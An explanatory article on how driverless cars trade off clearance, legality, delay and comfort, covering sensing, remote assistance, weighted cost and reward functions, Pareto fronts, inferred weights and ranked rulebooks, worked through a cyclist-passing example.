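# How driverless cars weigh competing factors, and how their safety is tested

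## How a driverless car chooses what to do

A driverless car does all of its own driving, with nobody at the wheel. The hardware and software that do this are its automated driving system (ADS). Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Each car has to choose, many times a second, where to go next and how fast. It often has to give up a little of one thing (time, smoothness, space around the car, strict compliance with traffic law) to get more of another. Developers have to design the ADS to make these trade-offs, and then they, the regulators and the public have to judge whether the result is safe.

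### Who is driving, and where

Many new cars can steer and brake for themselves on a motorway but still need a human driver. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5. It reserves the term ADS (automated driving system) for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. At Level 2, which covers most of what carmakers sell today as driver assistance, the person in the driving seat must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 3 feature lets that person stop driving until the system signals them to take over. Level 4 needs no human driver within certain limits, and Level 5 would remove those limits.

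When a Level 2 system makes a poor trade-off, the human driver is responsible for correcting it and usually has the chance to. A driverless car has no human driver to correct its poor choices.

A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions in which its developer has designed the ADS to work. One domain might cover the streets of a single city in good weather, and another only motorways. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the level and the domain together as a promise that the developer makes to the public. The domain also lets a developer avoid some hard trade-offs. A company whose cars handle snow badly can exclude snow from the domain, so its planner never has to weigh progress against grip on a snowy hill.

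### From sensors to steering

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. It can follow the cyclist, squeeze past within its own lane, or cross the line and pass with plenty of room.

The decision starts with sensing. A Waymo car carries three kinds of sensor, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains what each adds. Lidar measures distance with laser light to supply the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, while radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The car also uses a detailed map as another input, so the computer can concentrate on whatever is new or moving. Tesla's Cybercab, by contrast, has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. For the car behind the cyclist,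 sensing produces something like "bicycle ten metres ahead at 15 km/h, solid line to the left, nothing oncoming before the bend".

Next, the ADS predicts what everyone else will do over the following few seconds. The cyclist will probably hold a straight line but may swing out around a drain, and a van may come round the bend. A useful prediction therefore includes several possible outcomes and an estimate of how likely each is. It also has to allow for the car's own effect on people, since a cyclist may wobble or pull over when a car is close behind.

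The planner, the part of the ADS that chooses the car's next movements, then generates candidate trajectories. A trajectory is a path with a speed at each point, usually covering the next few seconds. Some candidates will involve following and others passing, with different speeds and gaps.

The planner then has to rank the possible actions. Developers have a few broad methods for this, which real systems combine: a formula that multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results, a list of rules in order of priority, and a neural network trained to rank actions.

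Finally, the controls turn the start of the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. They use only the start because the ADS repeats the sequence with fresh sensor data a fraction of a second later. Passing the cyclist therefore involves many small decisions, and the car can abandon the pass halfway if the van appears, provided it has kept enough space to drop back.

In Waymo's system, a separate AI-based layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws after the trajectories are ranked and before the car acts. Waymo describes this layer as a hard backstop against any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The check can stop a bad plan but does not choose between acceptable ones, so the system still has to weigh those earlier.

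### Asking a person

Sometimes the ADS cannot determine with confidence how to handle a situation, such as an unusual road closure. It then sends a request to remote assistance staff, who answer the query or suggest a path but do not steer the car.

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works, and their replies are the fullest public account of it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote that its staff can give only information and advice, and that its ADS acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's reply describes a similar arrangement. Its agents do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends them a question, sometimes when it could have proceeded anyway, and keeps driving while it waits. Answers take seconds on average, and the ADS usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

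Waymo reports that about 70 of its agents are on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 43 cars, which makes it unlikely that people are secretly doing the driving. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds one way from the American centres and 250 from those abroad, a delay that would matter much more if the agents were steering. If the connection fails, the car looks for a place to pull over and stop, a state engineers call a minimal risk condition.

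Tesla allows its staff to do more. They may change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it remotely. According to Tesla's reply, an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then go no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

All of these companies maintain that the car will refuse bad advice, but in one documented case, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The inquiry's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), cites an investigation of the case by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator. The report also records that all seven companies declined to disclose how often their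 staff step in, so outsiders cannot work out how much of a fleet's good judgement comes from the software.

### Separate modules or one network

Engineers used to build each step of the sequence as a separate piece of software, with one module to find pedestrians, another to predict their movements and another to plan what the car does. With this design, someone can inspect the system after a mistake and see which step failed. But a programmer has to decide in advance what information the planner receives about a cyclist (position, speed, perhaps a hand signal), and the planner can't use anything the programmer left out.

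The alternative is a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs movements. Erez Dagan, president of the British developer Wayve, described his company's system this way to Auto Express. He contrasted it with designs that first build a full description of the surroundings and then use a separate layer to make decisions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained his company's switch to a single network at a conference in 2025. He said the modular approach had been easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

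For example, *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tesla that moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting its passengers' comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. With a trained network, nobody has to specify how many metres of wrong-side driving a smoother ride is worth, and nobody can look that figure up afterwards.

Waymo rejects both pure forms. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which two parts feed a third. A fast encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and their properties. A slower vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, interprets rare scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn round when a vehicle is on fire ahead, even if the lane is physically clear. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users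 will do and to generate the car's own trajectories. In training, errors in the final output adjust all the parts together, as they would in a single network. But the model also produces explicit representations of objects and road elements, which the validation layer needs to check a plan.

Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end", the industry's usual term for the single-network approach, describes how a system is trained, not how it is laid out. That seems right, and it makes the disagreement over designs less sharp. Understanding AI suggests that the designs may differ less than either camp admits, and notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" beside the main network. This view is based on company papers, talks and interviews, which may not fully match the software itself.

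Nvidia, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, combines an end-to-end system with a safety-certified conventional perception and planning system in its DRIVE AV product. It offers the product for everything from advanced driver assistance to Level 4. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a driver-assistance car, the end-to-end system does the core driving and the conventional system adds guardrails, according to Nvidia's announcement.

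The end-to-end side runs a model called Alpamayo, which *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes step by step. The model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It writes a short passage that links a driving decision to its causes; behind the cyclist this might be "slow down, because a van is approaching and the gap is too narrow". A second component then starts from random noise and refines it, over a fixed number of steps, into values for acceleration and curvature, which the software converts into a trajectory. This component draws on the first component's internal state, which covers the images as well as the written reason. The reason therefore influences the movement but does not fully determine it, and the two could be inconsistent. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports an extra round of training by trial and error to keep them consistent.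 If that works as its developers intend, engineers regain some of the explanation for the car's actions that they lost with the single network.

A conventional planner weighs competing factors while the car is driving, using a formula that an engineer can read. With a trained network, the developer does most of the weighing months earlier, by choosing what to reward or which drivers to copy. Waymo says it trains its models to be safe, comfortable and compliant, but it doesn't publish the relative weight it gives each.

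### No best option behind the cyclist

An example with invented but realistic numbers shows why the car needs a rate of exchange. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, the car is 2.1 metres wide including its mirrors, and the cyclist's outer elbow is 0.9 metres from the kerb. Traffic normally moves at 50 km/h, the cyclist is riding at 15 km/h, and the solid line continues for another 500 metres. Laws differ on whether a driver may cross a solid line to pass a bicycle, but in this example the law forbids it.

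| Factor | Follow | Squeeze past in the lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance to the cyclist | Ample, from behind | 0.5 m at most | 1.5 m, with the car 1 m over the line |
| Legality | Legal | Legal, unless the law sets a minimum gap | Illegal |
| Delay | Up to 84 seconds | Almost none | Almost none, if the road is clear |
| Comfort | Slow but steady | Little sideways movement, an uneasy passenger | Two sideways shifts |
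| Obstruction of others | A queue builds up behind | None | Oncoming drivers may have to brake |

Unlike the other two options, crossing also risks a collision with oncoming traffic. At 30 km/h the car needs about six seconds to gain the 25 metres needed to pass. In that time it covers 50 metres and an oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h covers 83, so the car needs about 135 metres of empty road. If the bend is nearer than that, the car would have to pull out without knowing whether the road is clear.

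The choice would be easy if one option were at least as good as the others on every factor and better on one of them, but none is. Following gives the cyclist the most room but takes the most time. Squeezing past is quick and perhaps legal, but it leaves only half a metre between the car and the cyclist's elbow. Crossing is quick and leaves the cyclist a decent gap, but it breaks the law and depends on the view ahead.

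Measuring the factors more precisely does not remove the conflict. Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving objectives from earlier research and gave each a measure of violation. Clearance to a cyclist on the road is measured by the largest shortfall below a chosen minimum distance. If the minimum is 1.5 metres, squeezing past at 0.5 metres scores 1 metre. Driving on the wrong side is measured by the area of the car that lies over the line, added up moment by moment. For a car just under five metres long, that area is nearly five square metres at each moment of the pass. Delay is measured in seconds, and physics does not determine how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance is worth.

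Even choosing how to measure a factor can involve judgement. By default, Chang and colleagues measure clearance to other vehicles by the single worst shortfall, but they also offer the sum of all shortfalls. The two can favour different trajectories, because the worst-case measure favours a drive that never gets very close to another vehicle, while the sum penalises one that stays slightly too close for a long time.

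### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a driverless car safe may mean that it injures fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo claimed in its reply to Senator Markey that, over their first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. Waymo made this comparison itself, and the figure is an average over all those miles.

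A driverless car might halve injuries overall and still be worse than a human at noticing people in wheelchairs after dark. Engineers and regulators therefore commonly demand that a car pose no unreasonable risk in any kind of situation it may meet. Waymo requires "the absence of unreasonable risk" before it releases new software. The first worldwide rules for driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, require manufacturers to demonstrate something similar, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). This standard is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable and for whom.

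"Safe" can also mean that the car obeys traffic law. This is the easiest of the three meanings to check in a single case, and the Waymo car failed it at the school bus, regardless of its fleet's injury record. But a car that obeyed every law would still often be hit from behind if it braked hard at every shadow. Passing the cyclist illegally on an empty road may also be safer for the rider than squeezing past legally.

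Different evidence bears on each meaning. Under one of the proposed UN texts, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would have to supply tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a structured safety argument known as a safety case, and monitoring after release. Researchers and public bodies add other kinds of evidence. Before a car drives, mathematical analysis can show what a scoring formula or a set of ranked rules commits it to. Training experiments show what a network learns from human examples or from rewards, and surveys record who the public thinks should bear the risk. Crash records give injury rates over millions of miles, while investigators reconstruct single events in detail. In recall filings, manufacturers describe what the software did wrong and how they changed it.

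## What analysis shows about weighted scores

The most common way to rank the car's options behind the cyclist is with a weighted formula. The planner scores each candidate trajectory and takes the one with the lowest score. The score is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ, where each f is a measurement, such as seconds of delay, and each w is the weight the designers gave it. Anyone who has the formula can work out on paper which choices it requires the car to make.

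### The cyclist scene in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the solid line ends after about 180 metres, so following the cyclist adds 30 seconds. The designers want a gap of 1.2 metres, and squeezing past leaves 0.7 metres less than that. Crossing the line breaks one rule and adds 3 seconds. The first set of weights is 10 per metre of missing clearance, 20 per crossing and 0.5 per second of delay.

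| Situation | Follow | Squeeze past | Cross the line | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per metre, 30 s delay | 15 | 7 | 21.5 | Squeeze past |
| 40 per metre, 30 s delay | 15 | 28 | 21.5 | Follow |
| 40 per metre, 60 s delay, oncoming traffic | 30 | 28 | Not possible | Squeeze past |

With the first weights, a metre of clearance is worth 20 seconds, and the car squeezes past. If that alarms the designers, they can raise the clearance weight to 40, which makes a metre worth 80 seconds, and the car then follows. But it switches back to squeezing past when the delay reaches 56 seconds. This happens if the solid line runs on for 360 metres, which makes the delay 60 seconds, and oncoming traffic also rules out crossing. A weight of 400 per metre would only move the switch to 560 seconds, just over nine minutes. A long enough delay outweighs clearance however high the designers set its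 weight.

Real formulas have more terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards and penalties for the time gap to the car ahead, the time left before a possible collision and jerky steering, among many others. *DriveMind* (2025) gives typical weights for one older design: 10 for a collision, 2 for keeping to the lane, 1 for speed and 0.5 for smooth steering. That design uses reinforcement learning, which trains a driving system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so both can fail in the same ways.

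### Eight checks on published reward functions

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published from 2017 to 2020 in leading conferences and respected journals. They studied ten closely, and had to write to the researchers for details missing from nine of those papers. They then drew up eight checks, most of which need only the formula and some arithmetic. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the other four is a warning.

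| Check | What it looks for | What the publications showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19, and arguably 15 |
| 2. Order of preference | A bad drive that scores above a better one | 7 of the 9 functions that allowed the test |
| 3. Indifference point | More tolerance of crashes than people have | All 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Reward for behaviour that nobody wanted | No disasters, but one racing car clung to the middle of the track |
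| 5. Missing factors | Something important left out, such as passengers' comfort | No count |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms for one harm, such as collisions and repair bills | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers who adjust the reward until the trained driver looks right | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details, such as when a training run ends | 9 of 10 |

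Shaping means adding small rewards that hint at good driving, so that the learner gets feedback before it reaches a destination. These hints can backfire. One of the reward functions penalised every lane change, which would discourage the car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Mathematicians have found ways to add hints without changing which driving scores best, but the designer must keep the hints separate from the true reward. Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, none described keeping the two separate.

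The seventh check covers the practice of adjusting a reward formula until it works. Knox and colleagues consider this a problem, even though it sounds like ordinary engineering, because the designer fits the formula to one learning program, one length of training and one set of roads. When someone else then uses it under other conditions, its effects are unknown.

### A crash against a parked car

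For the second check, the team compared two drives. In one, the car travels properly until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking place. Anyone would choose the parked car, yet seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher score. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.)

The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. It takes away 2 points if the car moves fully into the wrong lane, and 0.00002 points for total collision damage, on the scale from 0 to 1 that Knox and colleagues report. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501, a parked car scores 0, and a car that completes the trip scores about 1,003. The formula therefore favours arriving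 over crashing, but it also favours crashing halfway over staying parked, which is a problem while a driver is still too bad to finish the trip.

The scores depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths that the original papers often did not state. Knox and colleagues state all of their assumptions and expect that other reasonable ones would not change the overall findings. That seems right, given gaps as wide as 501 to 0.

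### How many crashes a score accepts

The other two functions score the parked car higher than the certain crash, but a real driver faces only a risk of crashing. The third check is therefore to find the indifference point, the crash rate at which a function scores driving and not driving equally.

An invented reward function gives +1 per kilometre driven, −1,000 per crash and 0 for staying parked. A car that crashes once every D kilometres earns 1 − 1,000/D per kilometre on average, which is zero when D is 1,000. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked for any car that averages more than 1,000 kilometres between crashes, and lower for any car that crashes more often.

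One of the published functions, for crossing an intersection, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that waits out the 20-second limit scores −1, a successful 4-second crossing scores 0.8, and a crash halfway through that crossing scores −10.1. A success therefore scores 1.8 more than waiting and a crash 9.1 less, so about five successes offset one crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so crossing and waiting score the same on average when the car crashes once every 0.11 kilometres.

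The other function, for driving among pedestrians, has its indifference point at 1.02 kilometres per crash. (The paper's appendix prints a wrong intermediate value for this one, but the reward formula itself does lead to 1.02.)

Knox and colleagues compare these figures with crash rates from American police reports. Even under the stricter function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do, and still be acceptable. Their estimate implies that the drunk teenagers drive about 2,000 kilometres between crashes. Since they assumed that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, sober teenagers would drive about 75,000 kilometres between crashes. The comparison is a little unfair to the software, because a simulator would count many small bumps that are never reported to police, but these seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

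More recent reward functions can be just as lenient. One in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those terms alone, the reward for three arrivals would cancel out the penalty for hitting five pedestrians. The full function also has terms for speed, progress and smoothness, and the reward may not be the only restraint on the car, since the paper is about safe reinforcement learning.

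These reward functions were written for research, mostly for simulators. Companies keep their own functions private, so this analysis can't show what crash rates those functions imply for the cars now carrying passengers. It does show how easily competent researchers can write a reward function that nobody would endorse after seeing the crash rate it implies.

### Why designers keep the penalty small

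A bigger crash penalty would demand safer driving, but it could also discourage a system from driving while it is still learning. If the system earns 1 point per kilometre, a penalty of 75,000 points per crash makes driving worthwhile only if its crash record is at least as good as a sober teenager's. At the start of training, the system may crash every 100 metres. It would then lose 750,000 points per kilometre, so its best option would be to stay still. Driving would be worthwhile at that stage only if the penalty were below 0.1 points.

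According to *DriveMind*, when a collision penalty is the only term in the score, the best strategy is often not to move. When the score has more terms but large safety penalties dominate it, the car drives too timidly.

Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can stall learning, but they do not accept a small one as the answer. A developer could start with a driver that already has some skill, perhaps from training on human examples. Or the penalty could start low and rise as the driver improves, until it reaches the value the designers intend. In most of the work they reviewed, however, the low penalty was part of the actual reward rather than a temporary aid to learning.

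Some recent designs are lenient on purpose. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), many simulated cars learn by driving among each other, and each car gets a randomly drawn penalty for hitting another vehicle. At 36 km/h the penalty is between 0 and 2 points, while reaching the next waypoint earns 0.25. The random penalties produce a mix of careful and reckless drivers.

Other designers change the formula so that speed can't simply offset danger. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) adds up speed and comfort in the usual way but measures risk separately, and training seeks the highest reward that keeps risk within a set limit. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors such as comfort, lane position and speed, most of which run from 0.1 to 1. If one of these drops from 1 to 0.1, the reward for progress falls by 90%, compared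 with 15% in a plain average of six factors. A collision replaces the whole score with −5.

In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) argue that penalties become harder to manage as the number of constraints grows. They instead build the constraints into a fixed set of manoeuvres, and the learner chooses only among those.

### Compromises that no weights can reach

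A weighted sum may be unable to produce the compromise a designer wants, even if the designer knows exactly what that compromise is. An option lies on the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one. If every weight is above zero, the option with the lowest total always lies on this front. But some options on the front never have the lowest total, whatever the weights.

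To see why, suppose the car can't cross the line but has a new option, again with invented numbers. It can wait 20 seconds for a slightly wider stretch of lane and then pass with a gap of 0.9 metres, 0.3 too little. This is quicker than following for 30 seconds and leaves more room than squeezing past at once. At 0.5 per second, the penalty for this compromise is 10 plus 0.3 times the clearance weight. The penalty for following is 15, so the compromise beats it only if the clearance weight is below 16.7. The penalty for squeezing past is 0.7 times the clearance weight, so the compromise beats that only if the weight is above 25. No clearance weight meets both conditions, and changing the weight on time doesn't help because it moves both limits in proportion.

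Each option is a point on a graph of delay against missing clearance, and the weights set the slope of a ruler laid across it. As the ruler slides outwards from the corner where both factors are zero, the first point it touches is the option with the lowest total. The compromise lies on the far side of the straight line between following and squeezing past, so the ruler touches one of those two first, whatever its slope.

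*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows that such hollows appear even in simple problems, such as when a robot can go round an obstacle on either side. The paper proposes scoring each trajectory by its largest weighted factor instead of the sum. With weights of 30 per metre and 0.5 per second, following scores 15 and squeezing past scores 21. The compromise has the lowest score, 10 (the larger of 10 for delay and 9 for clearance), so it is chosen. This method can choose any option on the front, given the right weights.

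How much this matters for driving is less clear. In one of the team's tests, a simulated car shared a three-lane road with a human-driven one and had to balance heading, lane position, speed and distance. Across 200 random sets of weights, the weighted sum produced 22 distinct solutions and the weighted maximum produced 29. The largest gap between neighbouring solutions was nearly twice as wide with the sum. But the sum scored 0.95 and the maximum 0.97 on a measure of how much of the possible range their solutions covered. The weighted sum missed some intermediate behaviour, but its solutions did not fall far short of the best available.

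Weights also make it hard for the designer to control the car's behaviour. In the original scene, without the new option or a chance to cross, raising the clearance weight from 0 to 21 doesn't change the car's choice, but raising it to 22 switches the choice from squeezing past to following. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) warns that densely sampling the possible weights can give a skewed sample of behaviour, and proposes a way to choose weights that spreads the results more evenly. The weighted maximum doesn't solve this problem. In *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) call the link between weights and the resulting trade-off opaque for that method too.

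In *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, Elayan and Kontar (2026) looked for the Pareto front in US government recordings of partly automated cars (SAE Levels 2 and 3) turning left at intersections in Washington and driving on a stretch of motorway there. They scored each moment for safety, efficiency and "interaction", which mostly meant smooth driving. Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were Pareto-optimal, and the paper concludes that balanced performance is rare.

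That conclusion seems too strong. The percentage implies a total of about 18,700 moments, and about 55 moments would have been Pareto-optimal even if the three scores had been independent random numbers. The method also compares moments from different situations, so a car in dense traffic can score lower than a car on an empty road even if it had no better option.

### Inferring weights from human driving

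Knox and colleagues suggest setting the weights by giving every factor a price in money, so that the amounts can be added without further weights. Governments already price some of these factors. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure it uses to judge small reductions in the risk of death.

Other factors are harder to assign a value to, or even to define. If a taxi service gets credit for each part of the route it completes, a service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would prefer the service that cancels.

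Another approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, infers the weights from human driving. For each of many recorded moments, a program generates the trajectories the driver could have taken and finds the one closest to what the driver did. It then adjusts the weights until the formula makes the drivers' choices as probable as possible. The usual version assumes that people mostly, but not always, choose options that score well, so a single odd choice does not ruin the result.

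*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) inferred weights from human choices for small one-person vehicles that travel in pairs. The inferred weights predicted those choices modestly better than equal weights did. If the published figures are averages per choice, the formula gave the driver's actual choice a probability of about 3.5% with the inferred weights, against 2.3% with equal weights and 0.8% by chance. The researchers changed several of the inferred weights before using them. Fitting the weights to single moments could not reveal faults that build up over time, such as the two vehicles repeatedly swapping sides or spinning on the spot.

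Better data would not fully solve the problem, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. A driver who follows the cyclist for 30 seconds when she could have squeezed past shows only that the missing 0.7 metres matter more to her than the 30 seconds. If time is weighted at 0.5 per second, any clearance weight above about 21 per metre fits. If she would squeeze past rather than wait 60 seconds, the weight must also be below about 43, which still leaves a wide range. Doubling all the weights leaves every ranking unchanged, and setting them all to zero fits any driving, since all options then tie. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls this ambiguity the main issue with one such method for learning driving styles. The usual version of the method reduces the ambiguity by assuming that people make mistakes in a particular way, but that assumption may be wrong.

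She may also have followed for a reason that the formula leaves out, such as a police car behind her. If so, the program will overestimate how much she values clearance.

The inferred weights can look strange as a result. For the decision to cut in front of another car, *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) inferred weights of 2.000 for safety, −0.175 for comfort and −1.733 for efficiency. The negative efficiency weight is more likely to come from overlapping terms that offset one another than from drivers being keener to cut in when it is less efficient. Three of the weights are exactly 2.000, which suggests that the search had an upper limit. Weights like these may predict lane changes quite well, but it would be a mistake to build them into a car as a measure of what drivers value.

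Asking people directly can narrow the range of possible weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a program that invents pairs of outcomes and asks which is better. It picks pairs whose ranking depends on which of the remaining weights are used, so each answer rules some of them out. A useful question for the driver behind the cyclist would be whether she would wait 45 seconds to avoid squeezing past. In the paper's tests, which included motorway driving, a formula or a language model answered instead of people.

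The same team asked a language model to write the reward function. Even with a very detailed description of the goal, the model often wrote a function no closer to the intended reward than the one it wrote with no description.

Knox and colleagues raise another objection that applies to all learned rewards. Checking whether the inferred weights are right would require knowing the true ones, and if those were known, nobody would need to infer them. The eight checks allow a partial test because they work on learned formulas as well as handwritten ones.

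### Why weighted sums remain common

Despite these faults, the weighted sum is still the standard method, and speed is one good reason. A planner that searches a network of possible moves can quickly find the path with the lowest weighted sum. The same search with the weighted maximum is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the network grows. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that cuts the running time of earlier weighted-maximum planners by a factor of 10 to 100 but does not guarantee the best answer. Wilde and colleagues find that the maximum is not fundamentally harder for planners that adjust a smooth path instead of searching a network, so the argument from speed depends on the planner's design.

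A weighted sum also always returns an answer, because even if every trajectory breaks some rule, one of them still has the lowest total. A planner with several absolute limits may find that no trajectory satisfies them all, but a car moving at 50 km/h still needs an instruction.

Engineers can also tune a weighted score. If test passengers complain about hard braking, a developer can raise one weight and run the tests again. The effect may be uneven, as it was behind the cyclist, but the developer can see which number changed. A very large weight can also come close to an absolute rule. At a million per metre of clearance, the car would accept a 60-second delay to gain only 0.03 millimetres.

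A gain in a lower-priority factor could still offset some loss in a higher-priority one, and changing the formula does not prevent this. Razzaq and colleagues prove that no single score, weighted or otherwise, can reproduce a strict order of priority among factors that vary continuously. But a strict order, taken literally, would make the car wait behind the cyclist indefinitely to gain the last hundredth of a millimetre of clearance. Their planner therefore lets the designer set a tolerance and treats any smaller difference as a tie.

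## What can be proved with ranked rules and safe distances

With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one factor can always offset a loss in another. Designers who want to prevent this for the factors they care about most have two well-developed alternatives. They can rank the rules of driving so that a lower rule never outweighs a higher one, or they can calculate a distance the car must keep and prove that a car which keeps it will not cause certain kinds of crash.

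### Rules in order of priority

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the ranked rules behind the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company that belonged to the car-parts maker Aptiv. (A footnote warns that the account is simplified, that it skips most of the checking of safety-critical rules, and that it may not match the company's products.)

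They define a rule as a function that takes in everything that happens in a scene, including the movements of other road users, and returns a number. The number is zero if the car complied, and higher the worse the violation. They choose the measure with care because they assume that the car may have to break any rule one day. A speed-limit rule that gave 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise would not favor slowing down once the car had exceeded the limit. Counting the seconds spent above the limit fixes that. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can. They also treat no outcome as infeasible, so the car has to pick the least terrible option even when every option is terrible.

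A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, known in mathematics as a pre-order. Of any two rules, one may rank above the other, they may rank equally, or they may be incomparable. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. If the rules form a single list with no ties, trajectories are ordered like words in a dictionary, by the top rule first and by each later rule only when they tie on all the rules above it.

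This example reuses the cyclist scene and the invented numbers from the weighted version. Following the cyclist delays the car by 30 seconds, squeezing past leaves the clearance 0.7 metres too small, and crossing the solid line breaks one law and adds a 3-second delay.

| Order of priority | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance, legality, delay | Follow | Squeezing past fails on clearance, then crossing fails on legality |
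| Clearance, delay, legality | Cross the line | Squeezing past fails on clearance, then 3 seconds beats 30 |
| Legality, clearance, delay | Follow | Crossing fails on legality, then squeezing past fails on clearance |
| Legality, delay, clearance | Squeeze past | Crossing fails on legality, then no delay beats 30 seconds |
| Delay first, the others in either order | Squeeze past | No other option avoids delay entirely |

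When clearance ranks above legality, and legality above delay, the car follows for as long as it has to, even for an hour. The weighted car, by contrast, squeezed past once the delay was long enough. Anyone who reads the list can tell, without arithmetic, that the ranked car never gives up clearance to save time.

If the cyclist is replaced by a parked lorry too wide to pass within the lane, the car waits behind it for ever, because standing still violates neither clearance nor legality, while going round the lorry means crossing the solid line. Many drivers would follow a cyclist for half a minute but would cross the line rather than wait ten minutes behind a lorry. None of the six possible orders of the rules produces both behaviours.

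Leaving rules incomparable is useful because it gives developers some discretion. Suppose the rulebook puts clearance on top and doesn't rank legality against delay. Squeezing past is then worse than following or crossing, but those two are incomparable, so the developer may choose either. Censi and colleagues imagine national regulators writing a partial order of this kind after public debate, with companies filling in the rest. They prove that companies can rank two rules that had no ranking between them, merge rules of equal rank into one, or add a new rule at the very bottom without reversing any strict preference the rulebook already implies.

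Those operations have limits. A safety rule that everyone forgot would have to go near the top, where it could overturn rankings that people had already checked. One permitted way to merge two rules of equal rank is to add them up with weights, so a rulebook can contain weighted sums, but each sum stays within a single rank.

### Getting past the lorry

Censi and colleagues handle a similar problem to the lorry one, a car with an obstacle in its lane, by adding a rule. Any trajectory that ends up stuck behind the obstacle violates their top rule, "blockage", so stopping becomes the worst option. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle come next, with no ranking between them, and path length comes last. If the developer ranks lane keeping above clearance, the car stays in its lane and passes close to the obstacle, but with the opposite ranking it crosses the lane line.

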